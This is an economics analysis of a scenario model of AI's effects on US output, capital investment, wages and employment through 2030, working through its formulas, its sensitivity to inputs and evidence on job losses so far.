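The third term subtracts half of the saving on automated work. Spending shifts toward the remaining human work, so the economy needs less capital than it otherwise would. The last term is the cost of making capital scarcer. Firms use less capital when its price rises.

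The price itself comes from matching the capital firms want with the capital savers supply:

$$\Delta \ln r \approx \frac{1}{3.83}\left[mda + \frac{(1-\rho-0.5a)\,\psi md}{0.4}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the extra capital that firms would want if the rental rate stayed the same. The 3.83 is the sum of two responses to a one percent rise in that rate, a 3 percent increase in the supply of capital and a 0.83 percent fall in demand for it.

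In the modest scenario, m × d is 0.04, a is 0.30, and ψ and ρ are both 0.50, so mda is 0.012 and ψmd is 0.02. The bracket comes to 0.012 + 0.35 × 0.02 / 0.4, or 0.0295, and dividing by 3.83 gives a rise of 0.0077 in the rental rate. Output is then

$$0.012 + 0.010 - 0.003 - 0.0026 = 0.0164$$

or a little over 1.6 percent, within a tenth of a percentage point of the published result.

| Contribution to output, log points | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
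|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on work done with AI | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.240 |
| Workers freed by automation, net of new tasks | 0.010 | 0.068 | 0.270 |
| Spending shift toward human work | −0.003 | −0.020 | −0.108 |
| More expensive capital | −0.003 | −0.015 | −0.056 |
| Total | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.346 |

The columns may not add exactly because of rounding. The direct saving is the largest term in the modest scenario, while the term for freed workers is the largest in the other two. The freed-worker term doesn't depend on the gain per task. An AI system that does a review for $99 instead of $100 frees the lawyer just as completely as one that does it for $5, provided someone supplies the machines.

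### Which inputs separate the scenarios

Korinek and colleagues change several inputs at once between scenarios, so their results don't show how much each one matters. The paper's exact formulas make it possible to change one at a time. The table below does this under the simplifying assumptions that workers move between occupations instantly and at no cost, and that AI has no effect on the pace of research. Under these assumptions, the modest inputs give a GDP gain of 1.6 percent and the extreme inputs give 43.3 percent.

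| Input | Modest case, this input raised to its extreme value | Extreme case, this input cut to its modest value |
|---|---|---|
| Affected mass (m) | 4.1 | 14.4 |
| Diffusion share (d) | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| Gain per task (a) | 2.7 | 31.2 |
| Automation share and reinstatement ratio (ψ and ρ) | 3.5 | 23.8 |

All figures are percentages above the no-AI path.

No single change to the modest scenario brings its GDP gain up to the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent. Raising the first three inputs one at a time adds 2.5, 3.3 and 1.1 percentage points to the modest result, or about 7 in total, but raising all three together adds 22 because they multiply one another. That brings GDP to 23.8 percent above the no-AI path. Raising ψ and ρ as well adds almost 20 more points, although the same change adds only 2 points to the modest case.

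Diffusion has the largest effect in both columns, but only because its assumed range is wider. It triples between the modest and extreme scenarios, while the affected mass grows 2.5-fold. The two affect the GDP figures only through their product.

The small effect of the gain per task is more surprising. If AI spread as far and automated as much as in the extreme scenario, but never saved more than 0.30 log points on a task, GDP would still end 31.2 percent above the no-AI path. Most of the extreme result therefore depends on AI doing a large amount of work without people, and on the economy building enough capital for it to do so, rather than on AI becoming much better at each task than it is in the modest scenario.

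Field trials and developer surveys differ on whether AI saves 15 percent or 60 percent of the cost of a task. Resolving that difference would narrow the GDP range less than knowing how much work AI will do alone. For TFP, however, the gain per task matters as much as the other two pace inputs, because the formula multiplies all three.

The published extreme result is 32.4 percent rather than 43.3 because displaced workers can't change occupations instantly. Some produce nothing while they look for work, and others stay in cognitive occupations where their work has become less valuable. In the paper's test of different speeds of wage adjustment, GDP would be 36.6 percent higher if cognitive wages fell immediately to the level at which firms would employ everyone. So the difficulty of changing occupations accounts for most of the loss, and slow wage adjustment for the remaining 4 points. The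 same barriers reduce the substantial result only from 8.9 to 8.3 percent and make no visible difference to the modest one.

### How easily the economy can add capital

The elasticity of capital supply, ε, is 3, meaning that each one percent rise in the rental rate brings 3 percent more capital. Without AI, the rental rate is 11.5 percent a year, of which 5 points cover depreciation and 6.5 are the owner's net return. In the substantial scenario, the rate rises by 4.4 percent, to about 12 percent. The capital stock is then 1.044³, or about 1.138, times its no-AI level, which matches the published increase of 13.8 percent.

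Korinek and colleagues set ε at 3, half the value of about 6 that corresponds to a 2022 model by Ben Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo. In that model, households save more when returns are higher. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo considered their value conservative for their purposes, since much of the evidence suggests that the supply of capital responds less to returns. Their value also describes the long run, which their model economy takes decades to reach.

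Even half is generous for a period of less than four years. The paper itself acknowledges that a value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. It defends the value on the grounds that automated office work mainly needs computing capacity, which can be financed in a world market and built "in a year or two". At that value, a one-point rise in the net return, from 6.5 to 7.5 percent, would increase the capital stock by about 26 percent.

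Korinek and colleagues reran two of the scenarios with different values. An infinite ε means any amount of capital is available at the old price.

| Start of 2030 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial** | | | | |
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average wage, percent above the no-AI path | −1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 9.3 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 18.2 |
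| **Extreme** | | | | |
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Average wage, percent above the no-AI path | −9.2 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 30.1 |
| Capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 33.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 82.2 |

The 43.3 in the last column matches the earlier result for fully mobile workers by coincidence. Here workers still face every barrier to changing jobs, but unlimited capital offsets those barriers.

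GDP rises in every column, but the average wage can go either way. The TFP gain has to go to someone, and in a competitive economy the wage and the rental rate share all of it between them. For small changes,

$$\Delta \ln w \approx mda - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\Delta \ln r$$

where w is the average wage. If the price of capital doesn't change, workers receive the whole gain, which is 0.054 log points, or about 5.5 percent, in the substantial scenario. Each one percent rise in the rental rate takes two thirds of a percent off the wage. When capital is hard to add, firms bid up its price to get the machines that automation requires, and the increase can exceed everything that workers gain from higher productivity. The paper's first-order formula puts the turning point for the substantial scenario at an ε of about 1.3.

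At the other limit, where ε is zero, the economy can't add any capital in response to AI, and the output equation reduces exactly to Hulten's formula, 0.6 × m × d × a. In the substantial scenario, GDP would then rise by about 0.032 log points, compared with about 0.10 if capital were unlimited. So roughly two thirds of the potential gain depends on new capital.

The paper also notes that the model does not link the return on capital to the speed of growth. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now and may want a higher return before they do. Adding that link, which is planned, could raise the return substantially and would probably make capital scarcer in the extreme scenario, where growth is fastest.

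### How much investment the scenarios need

The paper gives the extra capital only in percentages. Without AI, the capital stock at the start of 2030 would be about 3.5 times GDP, or 117 trillion dollars at 2025 prices. Applying the published percentages to that stock gives the second row of the table below. Some of this extra capital would already exist by mid-2026, and the third row gives an estimate of that amount, based on the first-order equations.

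| Extra capital compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030, percent | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| Start of 2030, trillions of dollars | 2.7 | 16 | 66 |
| Mid-2026, trillions of dollars | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Average addition per year between them, trillions | 0.5 | 4.1 | 18 |
| The same as a share of GDP, percent | about 1.6 | about 12 | about 50 |

For comparison, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that AI investment in the United States will reach $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8 percent of GDP, and rise to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. The modest scenario fits well within those figures. The substantial scenario requires an annual average of more than four times the 2028 share. Goldman Sachs estimates that earlier technology buildouts peaked at 2 to 5 percent of GDP, so the substantial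 scenario would also require more than twice the highest of those peaks.

The two sets of figures measure slightly different things. About two thirds of the extra capital in the substantial scenario serves automated work, and the rest is ordinary equipment and buildings for a larger economy. Counting only the capital for automated work reduces the requirement to around 8 percent of GDP a year. But the bank's figures include spending to replace old chips, while the table includes only net additions.

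Companies have committed to spending much more than they have spent so far. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), based on a Bloomberg report, puts the total future commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at over $3 trillion, with $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. That is about a fifth of the spending still needed in the substantial scenario and about a twentieth of that needed in the extreme one. Some of the contracts run for decades, including Meta leases of up to 30 years, and some of the money is for things other than data centers, such as consumer devices and licensed content.

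Forecasts of AI spending could easily be too low. Alphabet's commitments grew almost eightfold in a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined spending plans for 2026 have risen from about $640 billion in January to between $720 and $740 billion. For 2027, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a forecast of over $1.5 trillion in capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies. That is an increase of 60 percent, up from the 50 percent the same analysts had earlier expected.

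If US AI investment grew by 84 percent every year from its 2026 level, it would total about $7 trillion between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, half of what the substantial scenario still requires. Few analysts expect growth that fast. In the consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the largest cloud companies' spending levels off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

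### Can world markets supply the capital?

Worldwide data-center spending is also too small to supply the capital the substantial scenario still needs, so the paper's argument that investors finance computing worldwide helps less than it might seem to. Quinn, in *Hyperscalers Push Global Data Centre Capex Toward $1.7 Trillion*, reports a forecast by the research firm Dell'Oro that global data-center investment will grow from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2030. If investment rose steadily, it would total about $4.5 trillion from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. Even if all those data centers served the United States, they would supply less than a third of the capital needed.

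Funding the investment is also difficult. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest cloud companies will spend more cash than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027, and reports that they are relying more on debt and leases. Construction faces delays too. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

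A stronger defense of the paper's GDP figures is that the model probably overstates how much capital AI needs. The model has only one kind of capital, which loses 5 percent of its value a year, as a mixture of buildings and long-lived equipment might. At a rental rate of 11.5 percent, the AI system that does $74 of reviews a year needs about $640 of capital. AI chips lose value much faster. If they lost 25 percent a year, their owners would need a rental rate of 31.5 percent to earn the same net return, and $235 of chips would provide the same $74 of services.

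On that assumption, if all the extra capital consisted of chips, the substantial scenario would need about 6 trillion dollars instead of 16 trillion, and the extreme scenario would need 24 trillion instead of 66 trillion. The 84 percent growth path would leave roughly 5 trillion dollars of working AI capital by 2030, after depreciation, which is close to the substantial requirement. But on that path, AI investment would have to reach about a tenth of GDP in 2029, twice the top of Goldman's historical range. The assumption is also too favorable, since chips need buildings and power, and the workers they free need ordinary equipment.

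The extreme scenario remains far out of reach on either calculation. Its investment also comes very late, because AI's share of the work grows fastest at the end. At least $27 trillion of the $66 trillion would have to be invested in 2029 by the paper's formulas, when GDP would average around $41 trillion. Replacing worn-out capital and maintaining the economy's ordinary growth would take roughly another $10 trillion. Investment would then equal about nine tenths of GDP, leaving little for consumption unless foreigners lent enormous sums. The model permits this because it doesn't specify how output divides between consumption and investment, and the paper allows for some financing from abroad.

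GDP also overstates how much better off people would be, because it counts all production, including the machines that replace worn-out ones. At the model's 5 percent depreciation rate, maintaining the extra capital in the extreme scenario would use up 3.3 trillion dollars a year of a GDP gain of almost 11 trillion.

Lowering ε to 1 makes the extreme scenario more plausible but still doubtful. GDP then rises by 21.3 percent, and the economy still needs 39 trillion dollars of extra capital. A real shortage on that scale would probably reduce the diffusion share. According to a footnote, firms keep automated work on machines only as long as the rental rate has not risen, relative to the wage, by more than the gain per task. Beyond that point, giving the work back to people would be cheaper. Long before then, high computing prices would discourage firms from automating more. The model can't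 show this effect because the diffusion share is an input, so AI reaches 60 percent of the work it could do by 2030 however scarce computing becomes.

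## Automation, new tasks and the search for new jobs

In the scenarios, pay and jobs depend on how much of AI's work still involves a person, how much new work appears, and how hard it is to change occupation. The model's productivity figure is the same whether AI reviews a contract alone or helps a lawyer review it faster, though the distinction matters a great deal to the lawyer.

### How much AI does without a person

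Korinek and colleagues set the automation share (ψ), the fraction of AI's task instances that it does entirely by itself, at 0.50 in the modest scenario, 0.75 in the substantial one and 0.90 in the extreme one. Firms in the model cannot choose AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, because they get the saving from an automated review only if a machine does the whole review.

The evidence comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", or only asks for changes to the result. Conversations in which the user learns something, checks work or develops it jointly with Claude count as augmentation. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up about half of use on Claude.ai, its chat product, and 77 percent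 of use by businesses that build Claude into their own software through its API. The modest scenario's value matches the first figure, and the substantial scenario's is close to the second. The extreme scenario's value of 0.90 represents a future in which people mostly delegate work to agents.

Later editions of the index contain mixed evidence about that future. Augmentation rose slightly on Claude.ai, to 53 percent of conversations in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that automation had fallen sharply in the API data. Part of that fall may reflect how the index counts tasks, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a programming job into many small requests that the index labels as distinct tasks. The June edition, the newest, has clearer signs of delegation. Anthropic (2026) found that when people produced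 blog posts and articles, the median conversation in its chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

All of these are shares of conversations, and the model needs shares of paid work. Someone who asks Claude to translate a document still writes the request and uses the result, so the model would treat part of the index's "automation" as assistance. Even heavy use of agents can leave people busy. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week.

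The public expects slightly less automation than even the modest scenario assumes. In the survey that accompanied the paper, the median answers imply an automation share of 0.47.

### New work for people

The reinstatement ratio (ρ) is 0.50 in the modest scenario, so one new task for people appears for every two that AI takes over. It is 0.25 in the substantial scenario and zero in the extreme one. New tasks in the model always belong to the cognitive occupations, and someone starts doing them immediately.

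The automation share and the reinstatement ratio together determine how much work people lose. In the modest scenario, people lose 50 of every 100 task instances that involve AI to automation and gain 25 from new tasks, for a net loss of 25. The net loss is 56 in the substantial scenario and 90 in the extreme one. These losses equal 1 percent, 6.75 percent and 27 percent of all the work people did before AI. AI is used in 7.5 times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but people lose 27 times as much.

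The historical benchmark comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019). Korinek and colleagues read their estimates as showing that new tasks in the United States were created roughly as fast as old ones were automated between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast between 1987 and 2017. The modest scenario therefore continues the 1987–2017 pattern, while the other two assume that task creation is slower relative to automation than in either period.

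Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates cover decades, though, and new kinds of work may take longer to develop than the three and a half years the scenarios cover. That makes even a ratio of 0.50 somewhat high if automation is fast. A ratio of zero looks too low, because new work is already appearing where people use AI most. Anthropic's employees now spend time on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to see what their agents are doing. Only some of this counts as a new task in the model, since the gain per task already accounts for the time people spend checking AI's output.

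### Why a small saving can shift a lot of income

Suppose a lawyer charges $100 for a contract review and AI brings the cost down to $99. If AI only assists, nearly all of the $99 still goes to the lawyer. If AI does the review alone, the $99 goes to the owners of the computers and software, so the whole wage for the task moves to capital even though the economy has saved only a dollar.

If the lawyer finds other work worth $100, workers' total income doesn't fall, but the labor share does, because nearly all of the economy's extra output goes to the owners of capital. The size of the fall depends on how much workers were paid for the automated work, and hardly at all on how much cheaper the machine is.

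In the substantial scenario, automation moves 9 percent of workers' tasks to capital, and new tasks make up for a quarter of that. The net loss of 6.75 percent would by itself lower the labor share from 60 to about 56 percent of income. The published result is also about 56 percent because two smaller effects nearly cancel each other. Spending shifts toward the remaining human work, which raises the labor share, but capital becomes more expensive, which lowers it.

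Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that replace workers but save little. The paper's exact formulas can isolate the effect of the saving if we assume workers change occupations instantly. Suppose AI takes part in 12 percent of task instances, automates 90 percent of those and creates no new tasks. The average wage ends about 3 percent above the no-AI path if AI saves 0.80 log points on each instance, but about 2 percent below it if AI saves only 0.30. In both cases, people lose the same tasks and capital becomes about 7 percent more expensive, but only the larger saving makes goods cheap enough to outweigh that.

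Korinek and colleagues give a harsher example in a footnote, combining the substantial scenario's pace with more disruptive AI and scarcer capital. GDP ends 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, while workers' total income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Keeping the income of cognitive occupations at its no-AI level would require a transfer equal to 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

According to the paper, compensation in such a case would consume most of the gains, but that overstates the problem. For every $100 of GDP without AI, workers in cognitive occupations lose about $6, while everyone else gains about $13.20, most of it as income from capital. GDP rises by the difference, $7.20, which already accounts for the loss. After a $6 transfer, the winners would still be $7.20 ahead. The transfer would take a little under half of their gains, not 84 percent, though that is still a heavy tax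 on the gains from a technology.

### From one job to the next

In a normal month in the model, 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs and look for new ones, and employers replace them. When employers want fewer people at the current wage, they first stop replacing those who leave, and they lay people off only if that isn't enough.

In the substantial scenario, employers hardly need layoffs. Cognitive employment falls fastest in 2029, by roughly 0.15 percent a month, and employers can manage this by leaving about a quarter of their vacancies unfilled. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by about 1 percent a month in 2029, faster than workers leave on their own, so employers have to lay people off. The model's formula for job openings also implies that cognitive employers advertise no jobs in a month when they are laying people off.

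An insurance administrator who loses a job can search in both groups of occupations. The search discount (μ) sets how effective the search is in the unfamiliar group. In normal times, when the discount is 0.17, an unemployed cognitive worker has about an 18 percent chance each month of finding another cognitive job and a 4 percent chance of finding a job elsewhere. If cognitive employers stop hiring, the worker has only the 4 percent chance of finding a job elsewhere.

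| Unemployed cognitive worker | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Monthly chance of a job in the other group, at its normal rate of hiring | 3.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Highest monthly chance the model allows | 13% | 6% | 3% |

The last two rows follow from the paper's matching formula, which limits hiring even when jobs are plentiful. If building firms and care homes had unlimited vacancies in the extreme scenario, the administrator would still have only a 3 percent chance of getting a job there in any month, so the search would take almost three years on average. The growing occupations also advertise faster in this scenario, posting half of their shortfall each month instead of a tenth, but that can't help much when so few applicants are able to take the jobs.

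### Where the search discount comes from

Korinek and colleagues estimated the value of 0.17 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, for 2010 to 2019. After removing apparent job changes that were only coding errors, they calculated that 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one in the other group. Among unemployed workers from the other group who found a job, 11 percent took a cognitive one.

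Both figures depend on which group was hiring more, as well as on how hard it is to cross. To separate the two, the authors converted the percentages into odds, 19 to 81 and 11 to 89. A hiring boom outside the cognitive occupations would raise the first and lower the second in the same proportion, so it disappears when the two are multiplied. The search discount counts once in each, which leaves its square:

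$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{19}{81} \times \frac{11}{89}} \approx 0.17$$

The lower values for the substantial and extreme scenarios are judgments, because AI hasn't yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure how they fare. The paper gives two reasons for them. First, some cognitive workers move to other kinds of work more often than others. Unemployed sales and office workers find 28 percent of their new jobs outside the cognitive group, compared with 10 percent for managers and professionals. A discount based on managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09, close to the substantial scenario's 0.08. Second, moving out of the group is presumably harder when much of an occupation is searching at once for jobs that other employers haven't created yet.

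The case for 0.04 has to rest mostly on the second reason, which the model already partly accounts for elsewhere. The matching formula reduces everyone's chances when searchers outnumber openings, and the posting speed delays the new jobs. The first reason depends on who loses work. If AI mostly replaces office and sales staff, who cross more readily than managers, even 0.17 could be too low.

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, expect job declines over the next decade to be mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport. They estimate that about 11 million US workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. About 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These barriers support a value below 0.17 when many people have to move, but they don't establish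 whether it should be 0.08 or 0.04. The median respondent to the paper's survey thought that a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, which the authors convert to 0.064.

### A loss of pay or a loss of work

In the model, pay for cognitive work falls only gradually toward the level at which employers would keep everyone. The rigidity parameter (ξ) is the share of the gap between actual pay and that level that remains after a year. It is 0.5 in all three scenarios, so half of the gap closes each year.

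Employers typically reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests a value near 0.9. But pay for newly hired workers follows productivity much more closely, which suggests a lower value. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between, reasoning that pay falls when a shock is large, visible and permanent. Pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, for example. They also reran the extreme scenario with other values.

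| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.75 | ξ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive pay, percent above or below the no-AI path | −42.2 | −11.5 | −2.9 | +2.8 |
| Pay in all other occupations, same measure | +70.1 | +33.6 | +25.8 | +21.1 |
| Cognitive jobs, percent change since mid-2026 | −1.3 | −21.5 | −25.9 | −28.5 |
| Cognitive unemployment, percent | 2.6 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |

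With fully flexible pay, almost everyone keeps a job but earns 42 percent less than without AI. With very rigid pay, those who keep their jobs lose no pay, but almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed.

Cognitive workers' total income, which is their pay multiplied by the number of jobs, falls by about 43 percent with flexible pay and about 27 percent with the most rigid pay. Because the elasticity of substitution is only 0.5, a large pay cut saves few jobs. Rigid pay therefore reduces the group's total loss but concentrates it on people without work.

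### Results by group

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive occupations** | | | |
| Pay, percent above or below the no-AI path | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Jobs, percent change since mid-2026 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, percent | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Total pay, percent above or below the no-AI path | −0.3 | −4.6 | −31.0 |
| **All other occupations** | | | |
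| Pay, percent above the no-AI path | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| **Whole economy** | | | |
| Total pay of all workers, percent above the no-AI path | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Income from capital, percent above the no-AI path | +3.1 | +18.9 | +81.4 |

Pay rises outside the cognitive occupations because demand for those workers grows with the economy while few people can move into their jobs. In the model, employment in this group rises by the growth in output minus half the growth in the group's pay. In the extreme scenario, output is 0.28 log points higher and the group's pay is 0.29 log points higher, so employment rises by 0.28 − 0.145 = 0.135 log points, or about 14 percent. Unemployment among these workers falls from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent.

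In the substantial scenario, most workers who have to change occupation do so. According to Anthropic's explorer, displacement affects 2.5 percent of all workers by 2030, made up of 1.8 percent who have moved into other occupations and 0.7 percent who still need to. In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose jobs equal to about 13 percent of the labor force. Employment in other occupations grows by about 5 percent of the labor force, and the remaining 8 percent is added to unemployment.

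Workers' total income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, because their share of GDP falls from about 60 to 45 percent while GDP is 32 percent higher. But income equal to about 12 percent of no-AI GDP shifts from cognitive occupations to all other occupations. For every $100 of GDP without AI, the pay of cognitive occupations falls from about $37 to $26, and the pay of all other occupations rises from about $23 to $34. Income from capital rises from $40 to almost $73.

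### What compensation would cost

Restoring the $11.60 that cognitive occupations lose would take about 9 percent of the larger GDP, or almost $4 trillion a year. Korinek and colleagues compare this transfer to Social Security and Medicare combined, and say it would leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. That estimate is too cautious, apparently for the same reason as in the so-so example. The $32.40 rise in GDP already includes the cognitive occupations' loss, so the winners would keep all of it after paying the transfer. Their income would be about 50 percent above the no-AI path, though nearly a third of the extra capital income would go toward replacing worn-out machines and buildings.

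The 9 percent figure is also an upper estimate of the compensation that would be needed in the model. It covers every lost cognitive job, including those of people who have moved to other occupations and earn a third more than they would have without AI. Excluding these people lowers the transfer to a little over 6 percent of GDP. In practice, many of them would need help too, because people who change occupation after losing a job usually take a pay cut, which the model leaves out.

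Compensating the right people would be harder than finding the money. More than a quarter of the loss falls on people who still have cognitive jobs but earn less. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed extending unemployment insurance automatically when unemployment is high, and topping up the pay of displaced workers who accept a lower-paid job. Neither measure would cover someone who stays in the same job on lower pay. Compensation on this scale is also unlikely to happen by default. Korinek and colleagues point out that it mostly did not happen in the American regions that lost work to Chinese imports.

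### Could exposed occupations grow instead?

Some of the economists who reviewed the paper questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Exposed occupations have to shrink in the model, even when AI only assists people, because the 0.5 elasticity means that half of the time saved goes into doing more of the same task and the other half frees workers for jobs elsewhere. But if cheaper legal advice led clients to buy much more of it, law firms could hire more lawyers despite needing fewer hours for each contract.

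More responsive demand alone would not stop cognitive employment from shrinking, however. With an elasticity of 1.5 and the modest scenario's other inputs, it still shrinks under the paper's first-order formula, about half as much as before. AI-assisted work would need more people, but not enough to replace the jobs lost to automation. At that elasticity, cognitive employment would grow if automation made up only a fifth of AI's work instead of half. So the objection is strongest if AI mostly assists people and customers want much more of what they produce. Individual occupations could also grow while the group as a whole shrinks, but the model cannot show this because it has only two groups.

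### What the model misses about individual workers

The model also cannot track individuals, as the reviewers pointed out. An unemployment rate of 17.9 percent could mean many people out of work for a few months or fewer people out of work for years, which are very different hardships. The low chance of crossing in the extreme scenario suggests that most spells of unemployment would be long, and people may lose skills and savings during them.

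Workers who keep their jobs will also fare differently. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. Automating the simple parts of an occupation leaves work that requires more expertise and pays better, while automating the expert parts lowers both the expertise required and the pay. The model gives everyone in cognitive occupations the same pay, so it averages over these opposite outcomes.

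The model also assumes that everyone who changes group first becomes unemployed, which probably makes its unemployment figures too high. In reality, occupations have shrunk largely as older workers retired and young people chose other careers. This avoids some layoffs but can leave new graduates without the jobs they trained for. The model cannot show this effect either, because it adds new workers to the two groups and the unemployed in proportion to their existing sizes.

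The model leaves out some demand effects. Displaced workers would spend less, which would raise unemployment, while building data centers would lower it. The net effect could go either way during construction, but would probably be to raise unemployment if investment stopped before displaced workers had found new jobs.

### Evidence on jobs so far

The clearest signs of AI's effect are in hiring. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Employers behave the same way in the model's milder scenarios, where they can reduce staff enough by leaving vacancies unfilled. As Anthropic customers, the companies interviewed are probably ahead of most employers in their use of AI.

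Young workers appear to bear most of the harm. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records to compare workers of different ages. According to Anthropic's summary of the evidence, employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the most exposed US occupations. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports on newer data showing that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, over a third said a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year.

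Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to administrative records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours worked in exposed occupations. The Danish and American findings can both be right, because an employer can stop recruiting beginners without changing the pay or hours of current staff. The Danish study also covers an early period in which people used chatbots more than agents.

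The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group. In a November report, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the institute estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The institute attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and treats AI as a possible cause.

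The model's formulas give a rough estimate of how much of that gap AI could explain. By autumn 2026, cognitive employment would be about 0.3 percent below the no-AI path in the modest scenario, 0.7 percent in the substantial one and 1.2 percent in the extreme one. Cognitive occupations employ about 100 million people, so that is about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 million jobs. If AI had caused the entire gap, job losses would already be larger than in the extreme scenario.

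AI is unlikely to have caused the whole gap. White-collar employment was already falling in 2023, when less than 4 percent of firms reported using AI, and a pre-pandemic trend is a doubtful guide to hiring after the pandemic. But AI would need to account for only a fifth of the gap to match the modest scenario, and a little under half to match the substantial one.

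## Why faster research adds so little in the model

In the model, faster research explains less than one percentage point of the extreme scenario's 32.4 percent rise in GDP, even though that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, according to Anthropic's explorer. By the start of 2030, AI has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.61 percent.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
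|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ideas because of AI, percent | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Final-year growth in ideas, percent | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 2.02 |

Korinek and colleagues describe the small effect of faster research as surprising. It depends on how research is funded and where AI's own improvement is counted in the model.

### From GDP to new ideas

In the model, AI increases research input only by making the economy larger. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, 3.5 percent in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends 0.28 log points, or 32 percent, above the no-AI path, so research input does too.

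Research then produces ideas according to

$$g_A = \frac{\nu R}{A^{2.86}}$$

where A is the stock of ideas, g_A its yearly growth rate, R research input and ν a constant. With 32 percent more research, ideas at first grow 32 percent faster. But they would have grown by 1.67 percent a year anyway, so this adds only about half a percentage point. The extra research also comes late, because most of the GDP gain does.

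The exponent, 2.86, represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. With each 1 percent added to the stock of ideas, a given amount of research produces almost 3 percent less growth. Korinek and colleagues derived the figure from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. At that rate, research has to grow by 4.8 percent a year to keep ideas growing at 1.67 percent. GDP without AI grows by only 2 percent a year, so the research share has to rise.

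A permanent increase in research therefore raises the stock of ideas to a higher level, after which ideas grow no faster than before. An increase of 0.28 log points raises that level by 0.28/2.86, or about 10 percent, and the economy takes around 13 years to get halfway there. The paper's exact formula also gives the effect of larger increases. The table assumes that each increase began in mid-2026 and was permanent.

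| Research input, compared with no AI | Ideas, start of 2030 | Ideas, long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times as much | +1.7% | +10% |
| Twice as much | +5% | +27% |
| Ten times as much | +36% | +124% |

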